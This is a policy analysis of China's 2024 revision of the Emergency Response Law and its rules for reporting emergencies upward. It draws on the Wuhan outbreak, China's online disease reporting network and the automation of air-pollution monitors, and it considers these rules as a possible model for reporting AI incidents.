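# China's 2024 emergency reporting reforms as a model for AI incident reporting

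## Why did China change its emergency reporting rules after COVID-19?

The Emergency Response Law (突发事件应对法) is China's general law on disasters and other sudden dangers. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) adopted it in 2007 and revised it on 28 June 2024, effective 1 November 2024. The revision was a response to COVID-19, when news of the first cases in Wuhan reached the national authorities late and indirectly. Part of it concerns upward reporting, which means passing information from a firm, a person or a lower government to a higher government, as opposed to telling the public. Because the law covers all kinds of emergencies, its reporting rules could also be a model for reporting dangers from artificial intelligence (AI).

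The law defines an emergency as a natural disaster, accident, public health event or social security event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and needs an emergency response. Social security events include violent clashes and other threats to public order. The law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health events into four grades, from ordinary to especially serious, according to the harm they do and how far it spreads, but it sets no such grades for social security events. Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, compares the final text with the 2021 and 2023 drafts. The definition barely changes between them and is also close to the 2007 wording.

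Local government in China has several levels, rising from townships and urban subdistricts to counties, then cities with districts of their own, then provinces. The State Council, the national cabinet, is above the provinces. County governments have the first responsibility for emergencies on their territory and must act to contain them and report at once to the level above. If an emergency crosses a boundary, the government above both areas takes charge, and the State Council, under the premier, directs the response to especially serious emergencies. A county's report sent by the ordinary route can therefore pass through a city and a province before it reaches Beijing, and officials at each level may have reasons to hold it back or soften it.

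### How reporting failed in Wuhan

China already had a way around those stops for infectious diseases. After the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), it set up a national reporting network in which hospitals enter cases and several levels of government can read them directly, including the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing. Dali Yang, a University of Chicago political scientist who wrote a book reconstructing the outbreak, told Peaple (2024), in *Dali Yang*, that nobody used the network for the initial reports. Hospitals went through local offices instead. On 27 December 2019 the physician Zhang Jixian told her hospital about three patients with unexplained pneumonia, and the hospital told the district CDC. By 29 December there were seven patients, and the city and provincial health commissions knew. On 30 December the city commission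 ordered hospitals to submit such cases and demanded secrecy, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), a timeline adapted from Yang's book. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, learned of the outbreak from social media late that evening. National teams were in Wuhan on 31 December, but by then local investigators had defined a case as someone who had been exposed to the Huanan seafood market or was related to such a person. Zhang's first three patients were a family with no known connection to the market. On 9 January Wuhan's Zhongnan Hospital did enter two cases in the network, but they disappeared after the system confirmed the submission.

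Police reprimanded doctors who had warned one another about the outbreak. On 1 January 2020 the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for spreading word of SARS or a SARS-like virus, and national television broadcast the news the next day. The best-known of the reprimanded doctors is Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at Wuhan Central Hospital. On the afternoon of 30 December he told a chat group of former classmates that seven people from the market had SARS, and attached a laboratory result. An hour later he added that the infection was a coronavirus of a still unknown type and asked the group not to spread the message. Hospital managers questioned him the next morning, and a police station issued him a letter of reprimand on 3 January. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February. The National Supervisory Commission, the state's top disciplinary body, then investigated.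 It concluded that Li had not meant to disturb public order, that the reprimand was improper and that the police had broken procedure. It also found that he had forwarded information without checking it and that some of it did not match the facts as then known (Xinmin Evening News, 2020). The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to the family, and two officers received disciplinary punishments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*.

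The official and scholarly accounts agree on most of the dates but differ over what went wrong. The Commission described the city's notices of 30 December as orders to treat patients and search for cases, and did not mention a demand for secrecy. It blamed Li's treatment on one police station, although Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor 'Inappropriate,' Investigator Says* (2020) noted that he was one of several doctors reprimanded for sounding the alarm. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticized the findings for conceding that the reprimand was improper but going no further. Li's case is also an imperfect example of failed upward reporting, because he warned friends and colleagues rather than a higher authority. Zhang, who did report through her hospital, later received official credit for it.

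Yang gives more weight to incentives and lines of authority. Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games, its officials wanted to protect the local economy, the yearly political meetings were due in early January, and hospitals did not want others to know that their staff might be infected. Officials may have kept quiet without being explicitly told to. The structure of the health system made this easier, because each local CDC answers to the health commission of its own city or province and is not directly under China CDC's command. Yang also blames experts, some of whom kept the case definition narrow because they feared having to test too many people during flu season. Since few cases were counted, national experts concluded that the outbreak was limited.

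But local concealment explains only part of the delay. The national authorities had people in Wuhan from 31 December and approved the first public notice that day. On 1 January, a National Health Commission official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its results. China CDC raised its emergency response on 6 January and again on 15 January without announcing either step. The public learned that the virus was spreading between people only on 20 January, three days before the Wuhan lockdown. Better reporting to the national authorities would have given them fuller information sooner, but nothing in this record suggests that it would, by itself, have led them to tell the public.

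### From the 2020 plan to the 2024 law

On 17 April 2020, early in the epidemic, the leadership of the legislature's Standing Committee adopted a special plan for public health legislation, with 17 projects for 2020 and 2021. NPC Observer's *Translation* (2020) lists them all, including the Emergency Response Law, the Infectious Diseases Law and a new Biosecurity Law. A spokesperson for the Standing Committee said the pandemic had exposed "gaps" and "weaknesses". Shen Chunyao, the director of its Legislative Affairs Commission, likewise said that the epidemic had exposed problems in legislation (National Health Commission, 2020). Wei's *June 2024* (2024) counts the Emergency Response Law among the three projects most crucial to the plan, together with the laws on infectious diseases and border quarantine.

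The Ministry of Justice led the drafting, in a group with 16 member bodies that included the ministries for emergency management and public security and the National Health Commission. The State Council sent the result to the Standing Committee in December 2021. Tang Yijun, then minister of justice, presented it on 20 December, and the legislature's gazette printed his explanatory statement in 2024. Tang (2024), in *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*, named six problems with the existing law:

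- a system of leadership that no longer fitted the reorganised government;
- incomplete rules for reporting and publishing information, which harmed the timeliness and accuracy of what passed up and down;
- weak provision of supplies;
- limited capacity to manage emergencies;
- too little use of social organisations and volunteers;
- unclear protection for the rights of organisations and individuals.

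So information was one of several concerns. Tang did not mention Wuhan, and he credited the 2007 law with contributing to China's successes against the virus.

Tang proposed four remedies for the flow of information. The state would build up systems for publishing information about emergencies and for press coverage of them. It would introduce direct online reporting, which enters reports into a shared computer system that higher levels can read immediately, and automatic rapid reporting, in which instruments or software send reports without a human decision. It would strengthen emergency communications and broadcasting. The law would also forbid anyone to instruct others to report late, falsely or not at all, or to obstruct another person's report. Only the online and automatic systems and the ban on interference directly address upward reporting. Tang also proposed a channel for complaints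 about officials who neglect their emergency duties, but he listed it among the measures for mobilising society.

Tang's diagnosis, that the rules were incomplete, is narrower than Yang's. If it is right, more complete rules should fix the problem. But if officials kept quiet because they feared the consequences of reporting bad news, new rules help only to the extent that they change those consequences or take the decision away from local officials. The ban on interference is meant to change the consequences, and direct online reporting is meant to bypass local officials, so the reforms address somewhat more than incomplete rules. Neither measure changes the fact that local health bodies answer to local governments.

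The bill did not get its second reading for another two years. Lawmakers and their staff consulted ministries, universities and the public, and visited several provinces, including Hubei, whose capital is Wuhan. The Standing Committee took up the second draft on 25 December 2023 and the third on 25 June 2024, and adopted the law three days later. Lawmakers also dropped the bill's working title, the Emergency Response and Management Law, because they preferred the shorter name that officials already knew.

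Lawmakers kept the ban on obstructing reports or instructing others to delay, falsify or conceal them, but Wei's comparison shows that other provisions on information changed. The 2021 draft required people to report an emergency once they learned of it, and the final law also requires them to report abnormal signs that one may be coming. Lawmakers narrowed the general ban on spreading false information about emergencies to people who spread it deliberately, which matters in cases like Li's, where an honest warning was partly wrong. Both drafts gave people the right to take a complaint about local failures to a higher government. The final text refers only to the "relevant" governments and departments, so it no longer explicitly guarantees that a complaint will leave the locality. Lawmakers also deleted an article on handling state and work secrets in emergencies, though the secrecy laws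 still apply.

### What was already law in 2007

Much of the reporting system predates COVID-19. The NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) already required county governments to report an emergency immediately to the level above, and allowed them to bypass that level when necessary (Article 7). Any citizen or organisation that learned of an emergency had to report it at once (Article 38). Article 39 banned late, false, concealed and omitted reports (迟报, 谎报, 瞒报, 漏报), and officials could be disciplined for these failures if consequences followed (Article 63). The revised law still names the same four failures. It adds direct online or automatic reporting where the means exist, a ban on making or pressuring others to commit these failures, a duty on citizens to report warning signs, and a complaints system that keeps the complainant's details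 confidential. It also requires government departments to report to their counterparts at the next level up, whereas the 2007 text required them to inform only other departments of their own government.

The law in force during the Wuhan outbreak already prohibited concealment, and hospitals in December 2019 already had a system for reporting infectious diseases directly online. They did not use it for their first reports. This is a reason for caution about the reform, whose most technical remedy is to extend direct online reporting to emergencies in general. The ban on interference is more of a change, because the 2007 law covered officials who failed to report but had no express rule against superiors who told them to wait.

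The epidemic also exposed confusion over which statute applied. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that local governments were at first unsure whether to act under the Emergency Response Law or the Infectious Diseases Law, and later relied mostly on the latter. Article 2 of the revised Emergency Response Law now gives priority to the Infectious Diseases Law and other special statutes on public health emergencies, and the general law applies to whatever they don't cover. The Standing Committee revised the Infectious Diseases Law in April 2025, and NPC Observer's *April 2025* (2025) lists better disease reporting among the changes. A new outbreak like the one in Wuhan would fall under that law first. The Emergency Response Law's reporting rules will matter most in emergencies for which China has no special statute.

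## Who must report, to whom and how fast?

The revised law sets out reporting duties in nine articles. Organisations and members of the public report to local authorities, and local governments report to the governments above them. The table lists the duties roughly in the order a report would travel.

| Article | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Every organisation | Emergencies that might occur within it, and its precautions | Local government or relevant department | Promptly, as regulations provide |
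| 60 | Any citizen or organisation | Finding an emergency, or an abnormal sign that one may occur | Local government, responsible department or designated specialist body | Immediately |
| 78 | An organisation that suffers a natural disaster, accident or public health event | The event itself | County government | At the same time as the rescue |
| 61 | Specialist bodies, monitoring points and information reporters | Information about an emergency | Local government and its responsible departments | Promptly |
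| 17 | County government | An emergency on its territory | The next government up | Immediately |
| 61 | Local governments and their departments | Information about an emergency | Higher governments and their departments | As national rules provide (governments) |
| 62 | Local governments from the county up | Their own judgment that a serious or especially serious emergency may occur | A higher government | Immediately |
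| 64 | Local governments from the county up | Issuing a public alert | The next government up | At the same time as the alert |
| 69 | Local governments from the county up, and their departments | A social security event, imminent or actual | The next government up and its department | As regulations provide |
| 72 | The government running the response | An emergency that has happened | A higher government | No separate limit |

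### Reports from organisations and the public

Article 35 applies before anything has gone wrong. Every organisation must regularly assess its hazards, check its precautions and remove the dangers it finds. It must also report on emergencies that might occur within it. Most of this was already in the 2007 law, though the regular hazard assessment is new. The article leaves the details of reporting to other regulations, so how much a firm must disclose depends on the rules for its industry. It also doesn't require the recipient to do anything with the report. Article 33 separately requires county governments to investigate and register sources of danger on their territory, but they can do this through their own inspections without relying on firms' reports.

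Article 78 requires an organisation struck by a disaster, accident or public health event to rescue and evacuate people, contain the source of danger and seal off the site, and at the same time report to the county government. If the organisation's own problems or people have caused a social security event, it must report as regulations provide and send someone in charge to the scene to calm the dispute.

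County governments must set up a system of full-time or part-time information reporters in residents' committees, villagers' committees and "relevant" organisations. An information reporter inside a company could give the authorities a source of information besides its management. But the law does not specify which organisations need one, and it does not make these reporters independent of their employers.

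### When a danger becomes reportable

The public's duty to report, in Article 60, changed more than most of the others. The 2007 text (Article 38) applied to anyone who had learned of "emergency information", and the 2021 draft kept that trigger. According to Wei's comparison, the December 2023 draft applied instead to anyone who found an abnormal situation in which an emergency might occur, so it no longer mentioned emergencies already under way. The final text covers both possible and ongoing emergencies. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee explained the 2023 changes only in general terms, as improvements in how the authorities collect, pass up and handle information.

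Under the 2007 law, an employee who noticed a danger before it had done any harm could reasonably think there was nothing to report until an emergency had begun. The law required organisations to report emergencies that might occur within them, but it did not clearly put that duty on individuals. Under the new wording, an abnormal sign is enough reason to report, and the person who finds it does not have to prove that an emergency will follow.

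The sign must still point to an emergency as the law defines it. The law does not define "abnormal" or set a probability threshold, and two engineers looking at the same gauge could disagree about whether the reading is abnormal and how likely an emergency is. Dangers that build up slowly fit the wording less well, because the emergency must be sudden.

Official guidance to the public is also narrower than the law. In early 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *National Overall Emergency Response Plan* (2025). It instructs anyone who learns of an emergency to report it through 110, the police emergency number, or another channel, but that instruction does not mention abnormal signs.

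The revision also requires authorities to act on reports from the public, even those outside their responsibilities. The 2007 law and the 2021 draft did not expressly require authorities to check such reports. The 2023 draft required them to verify and handle a report promptly, or to pass it promptly to the right body if it was outside their responsibilities. The final text changes "promptly" to "immediately" in both places.

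But the body that receives the report, which will often be local, also verifies it. Article 60 does not require that body to send an unconfirmed warning to a higher level, or to tell the person who reported what it found. In Wuhan, a duty to verify immediately might have made the local investigators faster, but it would not have made them more independent or widened their case definition.

### From the county to Beijing

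Article 17 requires the county government to report to the next level, usually a city, immediately after an emergency occurs. If the county cannot control the situation, it must report that too, and the higher government must take the lead. Article 17 applies "immediately" only to the county's report. The city's report to the province and the province's report to the State Council generally fall under Article 61, which says local governments report upward as national rules provide.

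Departments must now also report to their counterparts at a higher level, so the province can learn of the same event by two routes, which helps if one is slow. The routes are not fully independent, because a department that answers to the local government may be reluctant to contradict it. The 2023 draft introduced this duty for departments and the one in Article 72, which requires the government running the response to also report to a higher government.

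All of that concerns emergencies that have already happened. Before the harm, information goes up mainly under Articles 62, 64 and 69:

- **Article 62** requires local governments to analyse information about hazards and from monitoring, to consult experts where necessary, and to assess how likely an emergency is and what it could do. If they conclude that a serious or especially serious emergency may occur, they must immediately report to a higher government. They must also notify that government's departments, the local garrison and any neighbouring areas at risk, and take precautions. The duty does not cover the two lower grades, large and ordinary.
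- **Article 64** applies when a natural disaster, accident or public health event is imminent or has become more likely, and the local government issues an alert. Alerts run from blue to red, so the article reaches lesser dangers too, but only once officials are ready to warn the public.
- **Article 69** covers social security events that are about to happen, and requires no alert.

A warning does not meet the test in Article 62 if local officials consider it doubtful or think it points at most to a large accident. Unless it leads to an alert, it may go no further than the local level. The 2025 plan lowers the threshold slightly. It bases upward reporting on the grades, but officials must immediately report any event that may develop into a serious or especially serious one, whatever its grade at the time. Someone must therefore still predict how severe an event could become. The plan also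 calls for monitoring in fields from weather and infectious disease to financial anomalies and AI safety, so that officials find early signs of emergencies.

A local government can make a skip-level report (越级上报), for example from a county straight to the province, if it distrusts its immediate superior or has no time to wait for it. Articles 17, 64 and 69 allow this "when necessary". The revision kept all three permissions from the NPC Standing Committee's 2007 text (Articles 7, 43 and 46) and only added a duty of online or automatic reporting alongside them.

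The law allows officials to skip a level but does not require it, so an official who never does so breaks no rule. It does not define when skipping a level is necessary or specify whether the bypassed government must receive a copy. An official who goes over a superior's head therefore has to justify both the report and the decision to bypass the superior, and has to keep working with that superior if the alarm proves false. Because officials take a risk by skipping a level and face no penalty for not doing so, the permission is probably a weak safeguard against a superior who wants to keep an incident quiet.

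The skip-level permissions also apply only to governments and, for social security events, their departments. Article 60 gives workers and firms no such permission. It refers to the "responsible department" without specifying that department's level, so a person could read it as allowing a report to a provincial or national department, but the law does not expressly permit this.

### Time limits

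These articles use "immediately", "promptly" or "at the same time", or refer to other regulations, and none sets a deadline in hours. Loose wording suits a law that has to cover floods, epidemics and riots, but a fixed deadline would make it easier to show that a report was late.

The published text of the 2025 plan sets no hour limit for upward reports. It requires local Party committees and governments to report to their superiors in a timely, objective and truthful way, and lists what a report should contain: time, place, source, type of event, extent of the damage, casualties, likely development and measures taken. The only deadline in hours is for the first press conference, which officials should normally hold within 24 hours.

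Workplace accidents have fixed reporting deadlines. The *Measures for Reporting and Handling Work Safety Accident Information* give the head of a firm one hour to report an accident to the county's work-safety regulator. If the accident is graded large or worse, the firm must also report to the provincial regulator within one hour. If it is serious or especially serious, the firm may also report directly to the national regulator. Regulators that receive the report must pass it upward and notify the police at their own level in writing. These skip-level rules are stronger than those in the Emergency Response Law because they require firms to report accidents graded large or worse directly to the province.

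The one-hour limit starts when the head of the firm hears of the accident, so a supervisor can delay telling the head without making the firm's report late.

The grades come from the State Council's *Regulations on Reporting, Investigating and Handling Work Safety Accidents* (2007). An accident falls into a grade if it meets any one of the measures:

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries, including acute poisoning | Direct loss (yuan) |
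|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Large | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million |

These thresholds are clear once an accident has happened, but they are of little help beforehand because they measure harm already done. The measures partly make up for this by also covering major near-accidents, in which people were in danger but the worst did not happen. The State Council's regulations exclude environmental pollution, nuclear facilities and defence research and production, so any deadlines in those areas have to come from other rules.

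Special statutes take priority over the general law and can also change the reporting route. Public health now has another such statute, the *Public Health Emergency Response Law* (2025), which ranks between the Infectious Diseases Law and the Emergency Response Law. An official in a new field without a special statute has only the general law, whose only deadline is "immediately".

### Example: a leaking chemical tank

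Suppose a worker on the night shift at a chemical plant smells gas near a storage tank and finds a valve dripping. China now has a special statute for such places, the *Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law* (2025), with its own chapter on accident rescue. According to Xinhua's *China adopts hazardous chemicals safety law* (2026), the law took effect on 1 May 2026 and covers storage and emergency response. Its specific rules would take precedence over the general chain described here, which applies where a special statute does not provide otherwise.

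The worker has to judge whether the drip is a routine maintenance issue or an abnormal sign that an emergency may occur. If it is the latter, Article 60 requires her to report it to the authorities immediately. She will more likely tell her supervisor. That is sensible, but it does not literally satisfy the article, which names only recipients outside the firm. The supervisor then decides whether to wake the head of the plant.

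The head of the plant has the harder task of deciding whether the leak is a hazard or an accident. If it is a hazard, the firm must remove it and report as the industry's rules provide (Article 35). If it is an accident, the firm must start a rescue and report to the county government (Article 78), and the one-hour limit applies. The law does not specify when a hazard becomes an accident. Nobody is hurt yet, so the casualty table does not settle the question, and a firm that expects to fix the valve by morning has an obvious reason to call the leak a hazard.

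Local rules can make this decision easier. In 2016, the rule for reporting work-safety accidents in Panjin, a city in the northeastern province of Liaoning, listed large leaks of hazardous chemicals separately from casualties. A leak was reportable if it threatened homes, schools, hospitals or certain important facilities. An accident that forced the emergency evacuation of 500 people was also reportable, even if nobody was injured. The head of a plant can apply such a rule by finding out how much is leaking and who lives nearby, without guessing how many people may die, and an inspector can check both facts afterwards. This makes a threshold based on who is exposed much more usable than one based on deaths when a danger has not yet hurt anyone.

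If he does report, the county regulator must immediately verify the report and decide whether the incident is its responsibility. If the chemical is running into a river and not drifting towards houses, the incident may count as pollution, which the work-safety regulations exclude. The regulator must then immediately pass the report to the department responsible. A disagreement between the two about what kind of event it is can delay the report.

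If the county government considers the leak an emergency that has already happened, it must report to the city immediately. If it thinks an emergency is only possible, it must judge whether the danger is serious enough for an alert, or for an early report under Article 62. It must also choose between sending what it has and waiting for confirmation, because the law requires reports to be both timely and true. It may also consider skipping the city and calling the province.

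City officials make their own assessment of the emergency's likely grade, which also determines who takes command. Under the 2025 plan, counties normally direct the response to ordinary emergencies, cities to large ones, and provinces to serious and especially serious ones. If workers close the valve within the hour, the city may have no reason to involve the province. If gas is spreading towards a school, the city should report immediately, even if there are no casualties yet, because the leak may develop into a serious accident. The plan also directs officials to raise the response level decisively for improbable but high-risk extreme events.

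The province makes the last judgment before the report reaches the State Council. If the accident has become serious, the firm may already have contacted the national regulator itself. The work-safety measures do not provide for such direct contact over a leak that has not yet hurt anyone, and the State Council will probably hear of the leak only if county, city and provincial officials each decide that it could become much worse.

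## Does direct online reporting stop information being held back?

Direct online reporting (网络直报) would shorten the chain of decisions in the example of the leaking tank, because every higher level with access can read a report as soon as someone enters it. City and provincial officials can still dispute the report but can no longer hold it back, although the person who makes the first entry still can. Automatic rapid reporting (自动速报) removes that person's decision too, because an instrument or a program sends the data. A river gauge can send a reading of rising water without anyone deciding whether to report it, although people chose beforehand where to put the gauge and what it would measure. According to Tang, both systems were meant to make reporting more efficient and open up the channel to higher levels.

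### What the 2024 law requires

Articles 17, 64 and 69 of the revised law all require local governments to report by one of the two systems where conditions permit. The law does not define the conditions or specify who judges whether they exist, and the clause sets no deadline for counties to have a suitable system. A county without one can still comply by telephoning the city.

These three articles apply late, usually when an emergency is under way or officials are ready to issue an alert. Article 62, on early reports to higher governments, has no clause on online reporting, and neither do the articles on reports from firms and the public. A company that finds a danger therefore reports to its local government, and the duty to report online begins only after local officials have received the information and decided what kind of event it is. With direct online reporting, a county's report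 can no longer stall at the city or province, but the county still controls the first entry.

Article 59 could reach further. It requires the State Council to set up a single national information system for emergencies. Each local government at county level or above must have its own system for collecting, storing, analysing and transmitting information, and must connect it to those of higher and lower governments, specialist bodies, monitoring points and "key enterprises" (重点企业). The article does not say whether data must flow between these systems automatically. If they do, a ministry could see a pressure alarm at a chemical plant as soon as the county does. If local officials select what to forward, the ministry would receive little that it would not have received anyway. The article also does not define a key enterprise, so an AI developer might or might not count as one. Nor does it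 list the data that such a firm must share or give the firm its own connection to the central government, since the firm's system connects to the local government's.

Local governments must also connect their Article 33 registers of dangerous sites to the information system, under national rules. Higher levels of government can then see where those sites are, but a register does not show when something starts to go wrong at one of them.

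### The disease reporting network

China has used direct online reporting for infectious diseases for more than twenty years, so there is a record to judge it by. Under the older system, according to *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases*, hospitals mailed monthly case totals to the county health department. The totals then went to the prefecture (the city level), the province and finally the central government. Until the mid-1980s this took 30 to 40 days. Some areas later used computers, but *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* notes that the figures still had to pass through every level until the end of 2003. The SARS epidemic exposed the harm caused by this delay. It also exposed a gap in the list of reportable diseases. *Beyond pilotitis* points out that local governments had no legal duty to report what doctors were then diagnosing as atypical pneumonia.

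The online network opened in early 2004. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts its cost at 250 million yuan for the central government and 480 million for local governments. By April 2014, all the centres for disease control used it, as did 98% of health facilities at county level or above and 94% of those in townships.

Health workers who diagnose a listed disease fill in a standard web form for each patient, and the case enters a national database. According to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017), the county, prefecture, provincial and national CDCs can each analyse cases from their own area and from the levels below them. A county office therefore can't keep a case from the province or from Beijing once a hospital has entered it.

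Since 2008 another program has searched these data for signs of an outbreak. For rare and severe diseases, a single case can trigger an alert. For common ones such as dengue, the program compares a county's cases over the past seven days with those from the previous five years. It sends the alert by text message to the county CDC, whose staff check it and investigate on site. Vlieg and colleagues report that experts consider the program sensitive and effective, but that it produces many false alarms and a very large number of messages. National officials can see the same data, but the county still carries out the first investigation.

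Reporting became much faster after 2004. In Fujian province, the median time from diagnosis to report fell from seven days in 2001–2003 to one day in 2004, according to *Study on the timeliness of the notifiable communicable diseases surveillance system* (2005). A broader assessment, *Evaluation of a Web-Based Notifiable Infectious Disease Surveillance System in China*, found that the time fell from five days in 2003 to 13 hours, and that reporting was 38.95% more complete than the average for the five years before the network. The size and suddenness of the change in Fujian suggest that the network caused much of it. But these are simple before-and-after comparisons, and China was also revising its disease law and spending more on disease control at the same time.

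Official figures are harder to interpret. At the launch, officials expected the network to cut the delay from five days to 1.4, according to AFP's *China launches nationwide epidemic reporting computer network* (2004). Ten years later, China CDC said that decision-makers learned of epidemics within four hours of an outbreak (Xinhua, 2014). In February 2024, the national disease control agency said that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours since 2021, according to Global Times' *China shortens infectious disease reporting time to four hours* (2024). The last two claims conflict unless they measure different intervals. Reporting also looks slower in local data. *基于2024年重庆市医防协同信息平台运用的传染病报告时限分析*, a study of 47 institutions in one Chongqing district, found an average of 8.70 hours in the first half of 2024, down from 10.68 hours a year earlier, before the institutions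 began using a platform that links hospital and disease control data.

Direct online reporting is faster, but it has not been complete. A national survey of 84 medical institutions, *中国医疗机构传染病网络直报管理工作现状调查*, found that they had failed to report 12.67% of cases. They sent 90.98% of their reports on time, but only 72.32% of the paper report cards matched the online entries. Missed cases were more common among inpatients than outpatients, and township facilities generally reported better than larger ones. If nobody enters a case in the network, no level of government sees it.

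Most of these studies measure reporting delays from the time of diagnosis. They show that the network largely eliminated the slow passing of reports from office to office, which was an important achievement. They can't show whether it stops hospitals or officials from hiding an outbreak, because concealment usually happens before anyone enters a case, and a case left out on purpose looks the same in the data as one a busy doctor forgot to report.

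### Listed diseases and unknown ones

The network works best when a disease already has a name, a test and a reporting form. For example, the share of malaria cases reported within a day of diagnosis rose from 85.2% to 99.7% between 2005 and 2014, as China moved from controlling the disease to eliminating it, according to *Comparative evaluation of the diagnosis, reporting and investigation of malaria cases*. A doctor who sees a new disease has no name, test or form for it, and has to decide whether an unexplained illness is worth reporting.

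China tried to solve this problem in 2004 by creating a category called pneumonia of unknown etiology (unknown cause). A patient qualifies with a fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a low or normal white blood cell count (or a low count of lymphocytes, one type of white blood cell), and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot to assess the pneumonia of unknown*, explain that a doctor who finds such a case tells a supervisor, who tells the department director, who decides whether to consult a committee of experts. The committee then decides whether to enter the case. For the diseases where early warning matters most, the procedure therefore brought back several human decisions that online reporting was supposed to remove.

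To find out how well this worked, Xiang and colleagues placed a trained officer in each of two large hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016. The officers reviewed the records of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections and found 335 who met the definition. The hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. In 76% of interviews about these cases, the responsible doctor did not know the system existed, and in 53% did not understand the definition. China had held no national training on it since 2008. At the hospital where some doctors knew of the system, all those with more than ten years' experience had heard of it, compared with 23% of those with less than five.

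One doctor told his supervisor about a patient with severe respiratory failure, the expert committee agreed that the case qualified, and the hospital informed the local CDC. But the patient tested negative for influenza, and nobody entered the case in the national system. A patient with a new disease would be expected to test negative for a known virus. The testing rules had the same weakness. From 2004 to early 2013, laboratories did not have to test further once they had ruled out H5N1 bird flu and SARS, according to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China*.

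The doctors did not mention fear of superiors among their reasons, though they might not have admitted it to an interviewer from the surveillance programme. The study covers only two hospitals, at a time with no known bird flu nearby, but the pattern continued during the large H7N9 bird flu epidemic of 2017. One of the hospitals sent 35 suspicious specimens to its local CDC, two of which tested positive for an H7 virus, but entered no cases in the system for unexplained pneumonia. The other also entered none, but it did report a confirmed H7N9 case directly to China CDC, so it was able to report directly once a test had identified a named disease.

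China has tried removing the committees, but laboratories and investigators could not keep up with the reports. When H7N9 first appeared in 2013, health authorities let doctors report unexplained pneumonia without committee approval. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, and the authorities restored the old procedure. Xiang and colleagues estimate that if all of China's more than 20,000 hospitals followed the definition of unexplained pneumonia, they would report hundreds of thousands of cases a year. Almost none would be a new disease. In their sample, 18 of 311 specimens contained seasonal flu and none contained bird flu.

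The committees therefore served a legitimate purpose by filtering reports, although filtering also gives people a chance to hold information back. A channel for unfamiliar dangers needs either a narrower definition or enough staff to check many false alarms. Xiang and colleagues favour the narrower definition, which would add questions about contact with animals and with other sick people.

Chinese experts still regard new diseases as the weak point. *Drawing on the Development Experiences of Infectious Disease Surveillance Systems*, a review in China CDC's journal, concludes that surveillance of new diseases urgently needs to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in a strategy report for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, likewise find that China detects new threats too late, issues warnings that are not accurate enough and integrates information poorly. China CDC's current rules for reporting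 infectious diseases, *传染病报告规则* (2026), open with chapters on named diseases, beginning with plague and cholera.

### Automatic monitors and air pollution

The best evidence that automation can stop officials from hiding bad news comes from air pollution. Chinese cities used to report their own readings, and many apparently adjusted them. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010 around the limit below which a day counted as a "blue-sky day". Honest readings should be spread smoothly across that limit, but in about half of the cities, readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) had a suspicious break there. Cities tended to report dubious figures on days when the manipulation would be hardest to notice.

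China then installed automatic monitors, and cities switched over on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates to measure how much the earlier reports had understated pollution. It compares reported pollution just before and just after the switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, a method called regression discontinuity. Changing the monitors does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution at the switch points to a change in the reporting.

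Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automated monitoring and stayed higher. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary by the American Economic Association, the journal's publisher, gives the average rise as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities but statistically significant in only 33 cities. This suggests that understatement was widespread but uneven. The new figures also affected the public, as online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch.

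Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), an independent team writing in *Replication*, reproduced the study's results and found that they held up under different ways of accounting for the weather. They also looked at satellite measurements of particles in the air, which city officials could not have altered. These showed no jump in the full sample when the monitors changed. One part of the sample showed limited evidence of a jump, but it was too small to matter. Real pollution had therefore stayed about the same while the reported figures rose.

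A new type of instrument might read higher than an old one for technical reasons, which could account for some of the rise. This is unlikely to explain most of it, given the variation between cities and Ghanem and Zhang's earlier findings. I am more cautious about applying the result to emergencies.

An automated pollution monitor continuously measures a known substance, and everyone agrees on what a high reading means. No instrument does this for a disease nobody has seen before. People also still control where monitors are placed and how well they work, so an official who can no longer change the figures may still be able to influence what the monitors pick up.

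Hospitals are now automating part of their reporting. The revised Infectious Diseases Law calls for systems that automatically collect diagnoses and laboratory results from hospitals (Article 44). Xiao reported in the newspaper Health News that by January 2025 the government had installed monitoring software for this purpose in 71% of larger public hospitals. A simpler system at a Guangzhou hospital detects likely cases and prompts doctors to report them. According to *闭环管理机制驱动的智慧化传染病监控系统的实践与应用*, the share of missed reports there fell from 12.82% to 8.78%. Prompts help doctors who forget, but a doctor can ignore them. Software that sends the data itself would reduce that risk, provided that someone has programmed it to detect the relevant patterns.

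### The 2025 public health law

The Standing Committee adopted the Public Health Emergency Response Law on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It covers major outbreaks, clusters of unexplained illness, mass poisonings and other sudden threats to health. For these events, it goes well beyond the online clause in the general law.

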